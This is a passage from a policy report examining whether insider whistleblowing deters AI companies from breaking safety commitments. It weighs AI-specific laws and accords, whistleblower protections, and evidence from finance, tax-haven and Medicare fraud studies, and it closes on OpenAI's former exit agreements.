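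Exposure also informs the company's own staff, many of whom may not have known about the breach. Curi describes how a small group of elite researchers has gained great influence at OpenAI and other leading companies. They are so scarce that competition has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

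There is some evidence that leaders respond to this pressure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI employees, including researchers, say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier".

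However, these examples all concern politics rather than testing or safeguards, and the researchers may be overestimating their own influence. OpenAI told Curi that its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. Other people close to the companies said executives were adapting to a public backlash and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents. The evidence therefore supports the modest conclusion that leaders of AI companies pay attention when their most valuable staff object in public. They would probably also worry about how these staff would react to a broken safety commitment.

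Researchers with scarce skills can threaten to leave without revealing anything, and a rival will usually hire them at once. The company would lose the value they add beyond their salaries, and the rival's gain would add to that loss. Few people have this power, and they may not be the ones who know about a breach. A junior member of a testing team is easier to replace, but leaders have to take that person seriously if their disclosure would make a star researcher resign. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October suggests that the tolerance for dissent has limits. Researchers would also have less influence if AI systems took over enough of their work.

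Customers probably exert less pressure. Shortening a test or omitting a safeguard may leave the product just as useful to them and bring it to market sooner, while most of the danger falls on other people. Customers who want a more trustworthy supplier also have trouble finding one, because outsiders can't easily check the competitors either. Governments and large businesses have more leverage because they can write safety requirements into a contract and end it after a breach.

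Investors may not mind a breach of a safety commitment that gives the company a lead over competitors. They have reason to object if exposure would bring lawsuits, resignations or stricter regulation, so their reaction largely depends on how others would react.

A stock-market listing gives AI companies a more direct reason to fear insider disclosure. Listed companies, such as Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, must regularly publish information about their business and its risks. Investors can sue over a materially false statement that lost them money. If a listed company told investors that it followed its safety framework when it did not, an insider who revealed the breach might also be revealing securities fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

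The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Some of its rules apply even before a company is listed. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that in 2024 lawyers for current and former OpenAI employees wrote to the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements broke its rules. But securities law protects investors, not the public, so it gives an insider little basis for a complaint if the company never misled investors or if the breach was too small for them to care about.

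### From a promise to a legal duty

The cost of breaking a commitment also depends on whether the commitment is legally binding. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord says that companies should have four layers of control:

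1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

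Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Basu (2026) described the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

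The accord could still strengthen the threat of disclosure a little. Its promises are specific enough that an insider could reveal a breach, such as a company keeping a bad result from its auditor. The accord would also give employees useful people to approach, namely the auditor and the board committee. But it sets no penalty for breaking a promise, and a president who wants companies to police themselves may not want to punish them. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two colleagues (2026) argue that under a voluntary regime a company shares only what it wants and hides the rest. Karl Koch is not neutral, because he founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for better protection of insiders. Their point still seems right when a company chooses its own auditor and decides what the auditor sees.

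Some newer promises are too broad for anyone to expose a breach. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, December 4, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had signed ten "Dumfries House Principles", which call for a human-centred approach to AI. It is hard to imagine a leaked document proving that a company's approach was not human-centred.

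SB 53, in contrast, has made it illegal since January 2026 for a large developer to break its own published framework. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The same limit applies if a company makes a prohibited false statement, fails to publish a required document, or fails to report an incident. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that the maximum was $10 million before legislators amended the bill.

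New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. As amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, it requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The earlier maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Members of the public can't sue under the act. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), so as of December 2026 no company can have violated it.

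The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice, which requires them to write and implement a safety framework. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company broke its framework, that would be evidence that it had neglected the risks, though not automatically an offence under the Act.

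| Commitment | Does it legally bind the company? | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | None | Signed in September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, to its own published framework | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, to its own published framework | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
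| EU AI Act | Yes, to assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The American fines are far too small to deter a valuable breach by themselves. In the earlier example, a breach would gain the company $100 million, and there was about a 35% chance that an insider would disclose it and be believed by outsiders. If the only loss were a $1 million fine, the expected cost would be about $350,000. Even a certain fine would be only 1% of the gain. But a company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. At the same 35% chance, the expected cost would be about $211 million, more than the breach would gain. This assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum, which regulators seldom do.

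The American laws can be useful even though their fines are small. A company accused of breaking a voluntary promise can just deny it. Under SB 53, a false denial may be a second violation, unless the denial was reasonable and made in good faith. An attorney general's finding would also be more convincing than a former employee's word, so it could hurt the company's reputation and its relations with staff more than the fine would.

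### Legal protection for insiders

Making a promise legally binding also helps people who might report a breach of it. The Institute for Law & AI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important protection for employees of frontier AI companies, most of which have their headquarters in the state. The section forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report a violation of any law, either to the government or inside the company. Until SB 53 made it illegal for a company to break its published framework, this protection was of little use to someone reporting a broken safety policy. SB 53 should also make it easier to use the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets. Someone who reports a breach of a separate voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's, still gets neither benefit unless the breach also violates a law.

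SB 53 adds protection for people who report to regulators or to their employer. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, explains that this protection covers reports of violations of the act and of dangers to public health or safety that result from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who reports that the company broke its published framework doesn't have to show that the breach posed such a risk.

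SB 53's protection is otherwise narrow. It applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it. An engineer on another team who learns of a breach by chance has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal news site, notes that people who enforce their rights under SB 53 can obtain only injunctions and attorneys' fees. A court could order the company to stop retaliating, but the act itself provides no compensation for lost stock. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards.

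No equivalent federal law covers AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither version when Sayidali and colleagues described them in August. The bill would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone broke a law. This standard would help an employee who discovers a danger that the company's framework doesn't mention. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. The amendment covers contractors as well as employees.

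The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further in that it can protect people who go public, if an official report has led to no appropriate action in time or if they have good reason to believe there is an imminent danger to the public. An employer that punishes someone who has reported a breach has to show that it acted for other reasons. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in 2025 that the EU had also opened a secure tool for reports about AI. But most people who train frontier models work in the United States, and it is doubtful how much the directive would help someone fired in San Francisco.

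None of these AI laws pays whistleblowers. Beri and Baker recommend giving them a share of the penalty, perhaps a larger one than the SEC's 10–30%, because AI insiders give up so much. They add that the reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the profit. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. That is small compared with what a senior researcher might give up, so higher rewards would probably require higher fines.

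### Quieter channels

Most of these laws protect reports to a regulator or an employer, not to the press. If insiders who would have gone to a newspaper go to an attorney general instead, the public may never hear about the breach. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets and security. Company leaders might prefer such a report to a newspaper article that their researchers and customers would read.

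The effect of an official channel depends on how many more people speak and what the regulator can do. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a new channel reduces each of the 40 insiders' chance of going to the press from 3% to 1%, but gives each a 5% chance of reporting to a regulator. The regulator believes a report 80% of the time, and when it does, its action costs the company $20 million. The chance that it receives at least one report is 87%. The expected cost of the breach falls from $176 million to about $97 million, of which $83 million comes from the press and $14 million from the regulator. More people now speak and more of them are believed, yet the breach has become profitable. The regulator's action would have to cost the company about $134 million to make up for the lost publicity.

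The evidence suggests that official reports often come before disclosures to the press, whereas this example assumes that they replace them. Half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% ended up reporting to someone outside it. In Transformer's article, a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers says that almost all of them try an official channel before they approach the press. Both observations come from people who eventually went outside, so they leave out those whose employer resolved the complaint and those who gave up. Still, an insider who gets no answer from a regulator can usually go to a reporter later, and can then more credibly claim to have tried everything else.

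A protected channel to a regulator probably strengthens the threat when it attracts people who would never have spoken to the press, and when the regulator can impose a serious penalty or publish what it finds. It may weaken the threat when penalties are small and the regulator keeps everything confidential. California's law is close to the second case. It does make inaction less likely, for example by requiring monthly updates to an employee who uses the company's internal reporting channel. Companies must also remind the relevant employees of their rights every year, which reminds leaders of those rights too. A confidential report that leads the company to fix a dangerous model is valuable even if it doesn't deter anyone else.

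### Trade secrets and unfounded claims

Companies have good reasons to prefer confidential channels. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a competitor's model weights or research secrets by hiring one of its employees. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Disclosure could also help malicious actors, as OpenAI warned in 2024. An official channel avoids much of this risk because an agency can examine the evidence without releasing it. The institute suggests that companies would worry even less if this were the only legally protected channel, but insiders would then have no protected way to respond if the agency ignored them.

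Executives also worry, as Transformer's article acknowledges, that employees could present any internal disagreement as whistleblowing and make the company impossible to manage. Some accusations will be false, and others will come from sincere people who know only some of the facts.

Journalists and regulators can undo the threat by believing unfounded accusations too easily, as well as by never believing accusers. A company gains from keeping its commitments only if doing so makes punishment less likely. In the earlier example, a company that commits a breach has a 35% chance of losing $500 million. Suppose outsiders believe accusations so readily that an innocent company has a 20% chance of the same loss. Keeping the commitment then reduces the chance of punishment by only 15 percentage points, which is worth $75 million. The breach gains the company $100 million, so it is still profitable.

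Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how many of them succeed. The SEC received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Reports that earned no award weren't necessarily false, since awards can come years later and go only to people whose information leads to a large penalty. But such an office still has a lot of sorting to do, and critics of the SEC's programme say it has only 30 to 50 staff for this work. An office that is too small will miss true reports, and potential whistleblowers who hear about that will have less reason to come forward.

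## Evidence from finance, tax and health care

Researchers have studied how companies in other industries behave when disclosure becomes more likely. They can't count the breaches that were prevented, so they look for changes in accounts, bank deposits or medical bills that don't appear in a comparable group. Some researchers followed companies after an accusation, but the studies most relevant to AI companies are those in which the risk of disclosure changed for a whole industry or region.

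### Companies that an employee has accused

Wilde (2017), *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, tested specific deterrence. According to Newswise, Wilde compared 317 large listed American firms whose employees had complained of retaliation for whistleblowing between 2003 and 2010 with similar firms that had no known complaint. The employees complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, which also handles such cases. The accused firms misreported less for at least two years, and they also became less aggressive in reducing their taxes.

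Some of these firms might have improved anyway. *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, an article by the American watchdog group POGO, reports that the accused firms had been significantly more likely to misreport before anyone complained. This suggests that many of the complaints had merit. But it also means that Wilde may have studied firms when their reporting was near its worst, and a firm in an unusually bad year will tend to look better the next year whatever its managers do. Control firms that began closer to normal had less room to improve.

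Auditors may also explain part of the result. Kuang, Lee and Qin (2021) found that firms facing whistleblower allegations pay significantly higher audit fees, whether or not the allegation has substance. When auditors put more effort into the accounts for the year of the allegation, the firm is less likely to have to correct those accounts later. So an accused firm may report more honestly because its auditors check more, rather than because its managers fear another whistleblower. Investors benefit either way, but a firm that nobody has accused gets no extra checking.

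The comparison could also be biased in the other direction. If managers at the control firms heard about the complaints and became more careful too, the comparison would understate the total effect of whistleblowing, because Wilde's design can't detect general deterrence.

### Medicare fraud

Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has overbilled the US federal government can sue on the government's behalf. The company may have to pay up to three times the amount of the false claims, and the whistleblower keeps 15–30% of what the government recovers. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) estimates how many dollars of spending four groups of these lawsuits prevented in Medicare, the American public health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled.

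For each group, Leder-Luis built a comparison from other medical spending that had risen in a similar way without a whistleblower lawsuit at the time. Fraudulent spending often grows unusually fast, and few other kinds of care grow the same way in the same years, so he allowed comparisons from earlier or later periods and shifted them in time to match. He estimated savings as the gap between the comparison and actual spending over the five years after the first lawsuit, with future savings discounted by 10% a year.

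| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated cost figures to claim "outlier" payments, meant for very expensive patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| The maker of Botox promoted it for headaches, an unapproved use | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Hospitals kept patients overnight for a spine procedure that didn't require it | $214 million | $281 million |
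| Hospitals admitted patients who needed only observation or outpatient care | $172 million | $1.2 billion |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion |

Leder-Luis concludes that whistleblowers saved Medicare about ten times what the settlements recovered. However, 92% of the saving comes from the outlier payments. The other three groups together saved about $1.5 billion, compared with settlements of just under $1 billion. The total also depends on what one assumes would have happened without the lawsuits. If the suspect spending had stayed at its previous level instead of continuing to rise, the saving would be $5.6 billion. Another version of the method gives $27.6 billion.

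Leder-Luis calls the whole saving specific deterrence, because it concerns the kinds of fraud that the whistleblowers named. But three of the four estimates cover all providers of the relevant care, including those that nobody had sued. Medicare was making about $500 million a month in outlier payments when a whistleblower sued Tenet Healthcare, a large hospital company, in November 2002. The payments then fell by more than half. Part of this fall was probably general deterrence, since hospitals that had done the same thing could see that they might be sued too.

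Fear of whistleblowers isn't the only possible reason for the fall. The hospitals exploited a formula that Medicare used before 2004, so a change in its rules may account for some of the saving. In the spine case, the company that sold the surgical kits had allegedly encouraged hospitals to keep patients overnight. If it stopped doing so after the lawsuit, hospitals might have changed their practice without any fear of being reported. Such detection and correction would still be a good reason to protect whistleblowers, but it requires an actual disclosure, not just the threat of one.

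The four groups are also among the largest successful ones, and make up only about 7% of all health care settlements. About 36% of the 3,269 completed whistleblower lawsuits in health care recovered any money. Leder-Luis's figures therefore can't be multiplied to estimate the effect of the whole law, and he doesn't try to estimate how much fraud there would be without it.

### The first leak from a tax haven

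In February 2008, German police raided the premises of Deutsche Post chief executive Klaus Zumwinkel and detained him on charges of tax evasion. The evidence came from Heinrich Kieber, a former computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, who had sold customer files to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2017) identifies this as the first leak from a tax-haven bank and examines its effect on banks whose data had not leaked.

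They compared the deposits that foreign households and companies held in 15 tax havens with those in 23 other banking centres. Before the leak, deposits in the two groups had grown at about the same rate. In the first quarter of 2008 they almost stopped growing in the havens but kept growing strongly elsewhere, which left the havens more than 10% behind. The financial crisis is an unlikely explanation, because deposits that banks held with each other showed no such gap. The American prosecutions of Swiss banks are also an unlikely explanation, because they didn't start until August.

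Johannesen and Stolper then looked at the share prices of 38 banks with Swiss operations that American prosecutors later investigated for helping tax evaders, or that later admitted to tax-related offences. In the four trading days from the leak, these shares lost 2.2% more than the wider market's movement would predict. The banks that prosecutors later investigated lost 6.1%, and those that came forward voluntarily lost 1.2%. Swiss banks with no known link to tax evasion lost nothing.

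Weighted by bank size, the average loss is 3%, or about 30 billion Swiss francs ($27 billion). Johannesen and Stolper show that this is consistent with the fall in deposits. Ten percent of the foreign wealth in Switzerland is about 300 billion francs. If banks earn 0.5% a year on such money, losing it would reduce their annual profit by 1.5 billion francs. At a discount rate of 5%, losing that profit permanently is equivalent to losing 30 billion francs today.

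None of the 38 banks was LGT, so this is good evidence of general deterrence. Customers and bankers who had suffered no leak seem to have changed their behaviour because they now thought one was possible. But they could personally go to prison or face public humiliation, whereas a broken safety commitment would usually expose a company to a fine and its executives to embarrassment.

Twelve later events, including the publication of the Panama Papers in 2016, had much weaker effects. Deposits in havens fell behind by about 2.5 percentage points in a quarter with a later leak, compared with about 12 in the quarter of the first one. Share prices barely moved. Johannesen and Stolper suggest that people had thought a leak almost impossible until the first one, so they learned little from another. They checked whether the first leak had received more attention, but internet searches on the subject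 were no more frequent then than during the later ones.

People may already have taken the threat of leaks into account, so a small reaction to one leak doesn't prove that the threat is weak. Leaders of AI companies know that their staff talk to reporters, so one more newspaper story may not change their expectations much. A large penalty for a breach that an employee revealed could have a bigger effect, at least the first time.

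### Towns that lost their newspaper

The risk of exposure can also fall, as when a local newspaper closes. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examined nearby facilities of listed American companies after such closures. Legal violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The Rotterdam School of Management reports that this happened within three years. Since penalties rose much more than the number of violations, the main change was probably that violations became more serious.

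A newspaper's closure could affect these facilities even if the paper had never covered them, which makes this a fairly direct test of general deterrence. Heese and colleagues conclude that neither local economic conditions, the local level of fraud nor the condition of the companies explains the result. But they tested fear of the press in general, and reporters find some stories without help from insiders. Still, a newspaper's closure also weakens the threat from insiders, because an employee who wants to disclose something needs somebody to tell.

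Heese and colleagues used Violation Tracker, a database compiled by the research group Good Jobs First, so they could count only violations that were discovered. If newspapers used to help officials find violations, newspaper closures should have reduced the recorded number even if conduct stayed the same. In that case, the true increase was larger than the measured one.

### A law that rewarded whistleblowers

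The most direct evidence about insiders comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial law under which the SEC has offered whistleblowers rewards since 2011. The law applied to all listed companies at almost the same time, so researchers had no unaffected group with which to compare them. Berger and Lee, two accounting researchers, found a way round this in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*

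By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false claims acts broad enough to cover financial fraud. If one of these states' pension funds owned shares in a company, fraud at that company could count as fraud against the state, and an employee who reported it could claim a reward. Companies with such shareholders therefore already faced the threat of paid whistleblowers when Dodd-Frank took effect in 2011, while other companies faced it for the first time. If the threat deters fraud, the newly exposed companies should have improved more afterward.

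Berger and Lee measured fraud with the F-score, which estimates the probability that a company has manipulated its accounts. This probability fell by 12–22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. Radical Compliance's *Study: Whistleblower Awards Cut Fraud Risk*, a blog post for compliance officers, reports a sample of more than 6,700 companies.

The fall of 12–22% is relative to the existing rate of fraud. Berger and Lee cite an estimate that 11.2% of large listed American companies are engaged in fraud. Reducing that by 17%, the middle of their range, would leave 9.3%, a change from about one company in nine to about one in eleven. This is a worthwhile improvement for investors, but a similar effect on AI companies would leave most breaches in place.

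The state laws provide a second test. Lee found that exposure to one reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. Berger and Lee later put the reduction at 11.5%, and found that it was greater where whistleblowers could earn more. Because states adopted the laws at different times between 1987 and 2010, a single event such as a financial crisis can't easily explain these results.

*Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes separate research that used other measures and reached the same conclusion about Dodd-Frank. It also reports that American share prices rose relative to Canadian and global ones around key dates in the programme's development between 2009 and 2011. Investors seem to have expected the programme to benefit companies on balance. That makes sense for accounting fraud, which often cheats investors,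 but the same may not be true of broken safety commitments.

The companies in Berger and Lee's comparison group were also subject to Dodd-Frank. If they improved too, the law's full effect was larger than the estimate. A more serious weakness is that the F-score measures only how suspicious a company's accounts look, so it can flag honest companies and miss dishonest ones. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the models in Lee's earlier work look for signs such as inflated sales, overstated inventory and unusually high accruals, which are roughly amounts recorded but not yet received or paid in cash.

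Berger and Lee think part of the improvement comes from managers who aren't involved in any fraud. These managers don't know what their staff might report, so they tighten internal controls to find problems before a whistleblower does. This could matter at AI companies, where many breaches probably happen without anyone senior deciding on them. A chief executive who never intended to skip a test may still order a check to find out whether staff skipped one.

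### When protection makes reports less informative

More protection for whistleblowers doesn't always deter more misconduct. In *Whistle-Blower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) ran a laboratory experiment on employees who can report misconduct and prosecutors who decide whether to investigate. They compared a "belief-based" standard, under which employees could easily obtain protection, with a stricter "fact-based" standard.

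When protection was easy to get, employees made more true reports, but also more false ones. A false report can help an employee who performs badly and expects to lose the job, because the employer may not punish a protected whistleblower. The additional false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate any report, which reduced the deterrent effect. The stricter standard for protection lessened the problem.

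An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies break the law. At first, employees at 8 guilty companies and 2 innocent ones report their employers, so 80% of reports are true. After the law makes whistleblower protection easy to get, employees at 16 guilty companies and 24 innocent ones do so. Twice as many guilty companies now face a true report, but only 40% of all reports are true. If prosecutors investigate only when a report is more likely than not to be true, they will stop investigating, and guilty companies will no longer risk prosecution.

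Mechtenberg and colleagues could observe every participant's conduct directly, which researchers who study real companies can't do. But laboratory participants don't risk their careers, and real prosecutors can often judge from the details of a report whether to take it seriously. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act requires only a reasonable belief, so it is closer to the easy standard. A stricter standard would also have a drawback at AI companies, because few people there see enough to prove what they suspect.

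### Concealment that looks like deterrence

If companies respond to a threat by hiding their misconduct better, researchers can mistake this for better conduct. Suppose that 100 companies cheat, and that the accounts of 30% of them show warning signs. A researcher counts 30 suspicious companies before a new whistleblower law and 25 after it. This 17% fall could mean that 17 of the 100 companies have stopped cheating, or that all 100 still cheat but only 25% now show warning signs.

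| Study | What the researchers measured | How concealment could produce the result | Evidence against this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilde | Signs of misreporting and tax avoidance | Accused firms learn to avoid the signs | Auditors check accused firms more closely |
| Leder-Luis | What Medicare paid | Providers bill for the same care in another way | The estimates subtract increases in the most obvious substitutes |
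| Johannesen and Stolper | Deposits and share prices | Evaders move money to places that the data don't cover | Banks linked to evasion lost value |
| Heese and colleagues | Recorded violations | Companies hide less once the newspaper has gone, so officials find more | Officials also lose a source of information |
| Berger and Lee | Warning signs in accounts | Managers learn to avoid the signs | Audit fees fell after exposure to state laws |

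The Medicare data are the hardest to fake, because a hospital can't hide a payment from Medicare and still receive it. A recorded fall in spending on a procedure therefore means the government is paying less for it. Leder-Luis also checked whether providers switched to the closest alternative. In the spine case, inpatient spending fell by $539 million but outpatient spending rose by $258 million, so he counted only the difference. He couldn't check whether the same hospitals took up some unrelated fraud.

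The deposit data are easier to misread. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied treaties to share bank information, which the G20 countries pressed tax havens to sign. Their results suggest that evaders moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their own country rather than bringing it home. After the LGT leak, money that moved from one haven to another would mostly cancel out in the deposit data. But money that moved from a haven to a non-haven would widen the gap between them, by lowering deposits in the first and raising them in the second. New ways of hiding money in non-havens would also widen the gap. Deposits are also only about a quarter of the financial wealth in havens, so evaders could have switched into shares or bonds. The banks' share prices are some evidence against such a switch, since a bank that kept the same customers and held their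 wealth in another form would have lost little profit. But share prices can't show whether the customers who left began to pay their taxes.

The evidence on accounting fraud is mixed. Chicago Booth reports that audit fees tended to fall by 5% after companies became exposed to the state laws. Auditors can see more than the public accounts and probably charge less when they see less risk, so the lower fees suggest that the companies' conduct had improved, unless managers had also deceived their auditors. Wilde's study has no comparable check.

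Measuring harm directly would be more reliable. OSHA issues a press release about a violation only if the penalty exceeds a threshold. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) compared counties where a violation led to a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty was too small. Their sample included 554 press releases over two decades. After a press release, employees sent OSHA more tips, which led to more inspections and fewer workplace injuries. An employer can leave a minor injury out of its records, but would have trouble hiding a serious one. However, inspections themselves make workplaces safer, so the study shows that tips reduce harm, but not how much of the reduction comes from deterrence.

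Even if a company hides misconduct better from auditors or officials, the employees who do the hiding can still expose it. To escape that threat, the company has to let fewer people know, or choose them more carefully. None of these researchers measured how many employees knew about the misconduct before and after the risk changed, so their studies can't show how often companies responded this way.

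### How much carries over to AI companies

Most of the studies concern misconduct that the law defines fairly clearly. Medicare's rules state what a hospital may bill for, and a customer who hides a taxable account knows it. What the law allows can still change. American regulators approved Botox for migraine about two months after its maker paid $600 million to settle claims over promoting it for headaches. AI companies, however, write many of their own rules and often leave themselves room for judgement. The evidence therefore applies best to duties such as California's 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident, and poorly to a promise to reduce a risk "sufficiently".

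Financial rewards are a larger difference. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protected employees of listed companies, and Dodd-Frank added the reward, according to Radical Compliance. Berger and Lee therefore measured roughly the effect of adding rewards to existing protection. The AI laws so far offer only protection, so their effect could be much smaller. Kieber was also paid. Wilde's study is the main exception, because the complaints it covers concerned retaliation and predated the SEC's reward programme, but it tested only specific deterrence, meaning the effect on the accused firms themselves.

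Offering similar rewards to AI whistleblowers might not have the same effect. By 2022 the SEC had paid out more than $1.3 billion in 328 awards, an average of about $4 million. In the health care cases Leder-Luis studied, however, the median payment to whistleblowers was $250,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI.

Financial whistleblowers also report to experienced enforcers. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) found that cases involving a whistleblower ended in higher penalties for companies and longer prison sentences for executives. The whistleblowers may not have caused these outcomes, because people may be more likely to report the worst frauds. But the SEC can demand a company's accounts and compare them with what an employee says. A state attorney general who receives a report about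 a safety test would need staff who could judge the test, and perhaps access to the model.

Another advantage of the False Claims Act is that whistleblowers can continue a lawsuit even if the government declines to join it. Leder-Luis estimates that the 445 health care suits filed in 2018 cost the public less than $108.5 million, or under $250,000 each. New York's RAISE Act doesn't let members of the public sue, but the False Claims Act might apply to some AI companies, since it covers all claims for payment from the federal government. If a company sold a model to a federal agency under a contract that required certain safety tests, and billed for the work without running them, an employee might be able to sue. That would depend on the contract, and the act wouldn't cover broken commitments unrelated to a government customer.

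The harm from a broken safety commitment is also harder to measure than the loss from a false bill. In Leder-Luis's model, a whistleblower and their lawyer sue if π × s × R is greater than C, where π is the chance of winning, s is their share, R is the amount the government would recover, and C covers all the expense and harm of suing, including damage to the whistleblower's career. With a 50% chance of winning, a 20% share and a $50 million recovery, they can expect $5 million, which is probably enough to justify suing. But R depends on the damage already done. If a company skips a test and nothing has gone wrong yet, R is close to zero, and so is the reward, even though stopping the company at that point might prevent a disaster.

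A fixed penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on damage, but California's is too small to fund a large reward. To give AI employees the same incentive as a Medicare whistleblower with a large case, legislators would have to base penalties on something other than past harm, such as the company's revenue or the danger the breach created.

Finally, there are few frontier AI companies. Berger and Lee could detect a modest effect because they had thousands of companies to compare. If the twelve companies with published safety policies broke a commitment as often as large listed companies commit fraud, and whistleblower rewards reduced that rate by 17%, the expected number of companies in breach would fall from 1.3 to 1.1. No statistical test could distinguish such a change from chance. Leaders in such a small group probably notice quickly when a competitor gets into trouble, which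 could make each exposure a stronger deterrent than among thousands of firms. But researchers can't measure this deterrent effect by comparing averages, so they have to examine what individual companies did and why.

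## Evidence from AI companies

A list of reported breaches is weak evidence that the threat of disclosure fails, because the breaches it prevents never make the news. Suppose that in one year leaders at the frontier companies consider 20 breaches, fear of exposure stops 12 of them, and reporters find out about 3 of the other 8. The public would read about those 3 but not about the 12 that the threat prevented.

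Better evidence would be something more likely to happen if leaders fear exposure than if they don't. The most direct would be an internal document in which leaders weigh the risk of exposure, such as an email advising against skipping a test because the testing team would disclose it. Courts and legislators sometimes obtain such documents. But most of what the public knows about decisions at AI companies comes from anonymous sources and the companies' own statements, and neither is a reliable guide to motives.

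Researchers could also test whether a single company behaves better when more people can expose it, as the finance and tax studies did for whole industries.

A company may also report its own failure promptly because it expects somebody else to reveal it. Reporting first lets the company choose the timing and wording. A prompt report suggests that leaders take exposure seriously, but only after something has gone wrong. It also doesn't show whom they fear, since a victim or an outside researcher might reveal the failure as easily as an employee.

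### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take away the equity of departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman backed down only after the dispute became public. Exposure led OpenAI to correct the practice, but the risk of exposure had not deterred the company from adopting it.

This failure is a little surprising. OpenAI presented the terms to departing employees, so more people knew about them with every departure, and some of those people were leaving because they distrusted the company. However, anyone who complained publicly risked losing the money at stake. Leaders may have thought this would keep everybody quiet, and for a time it did.

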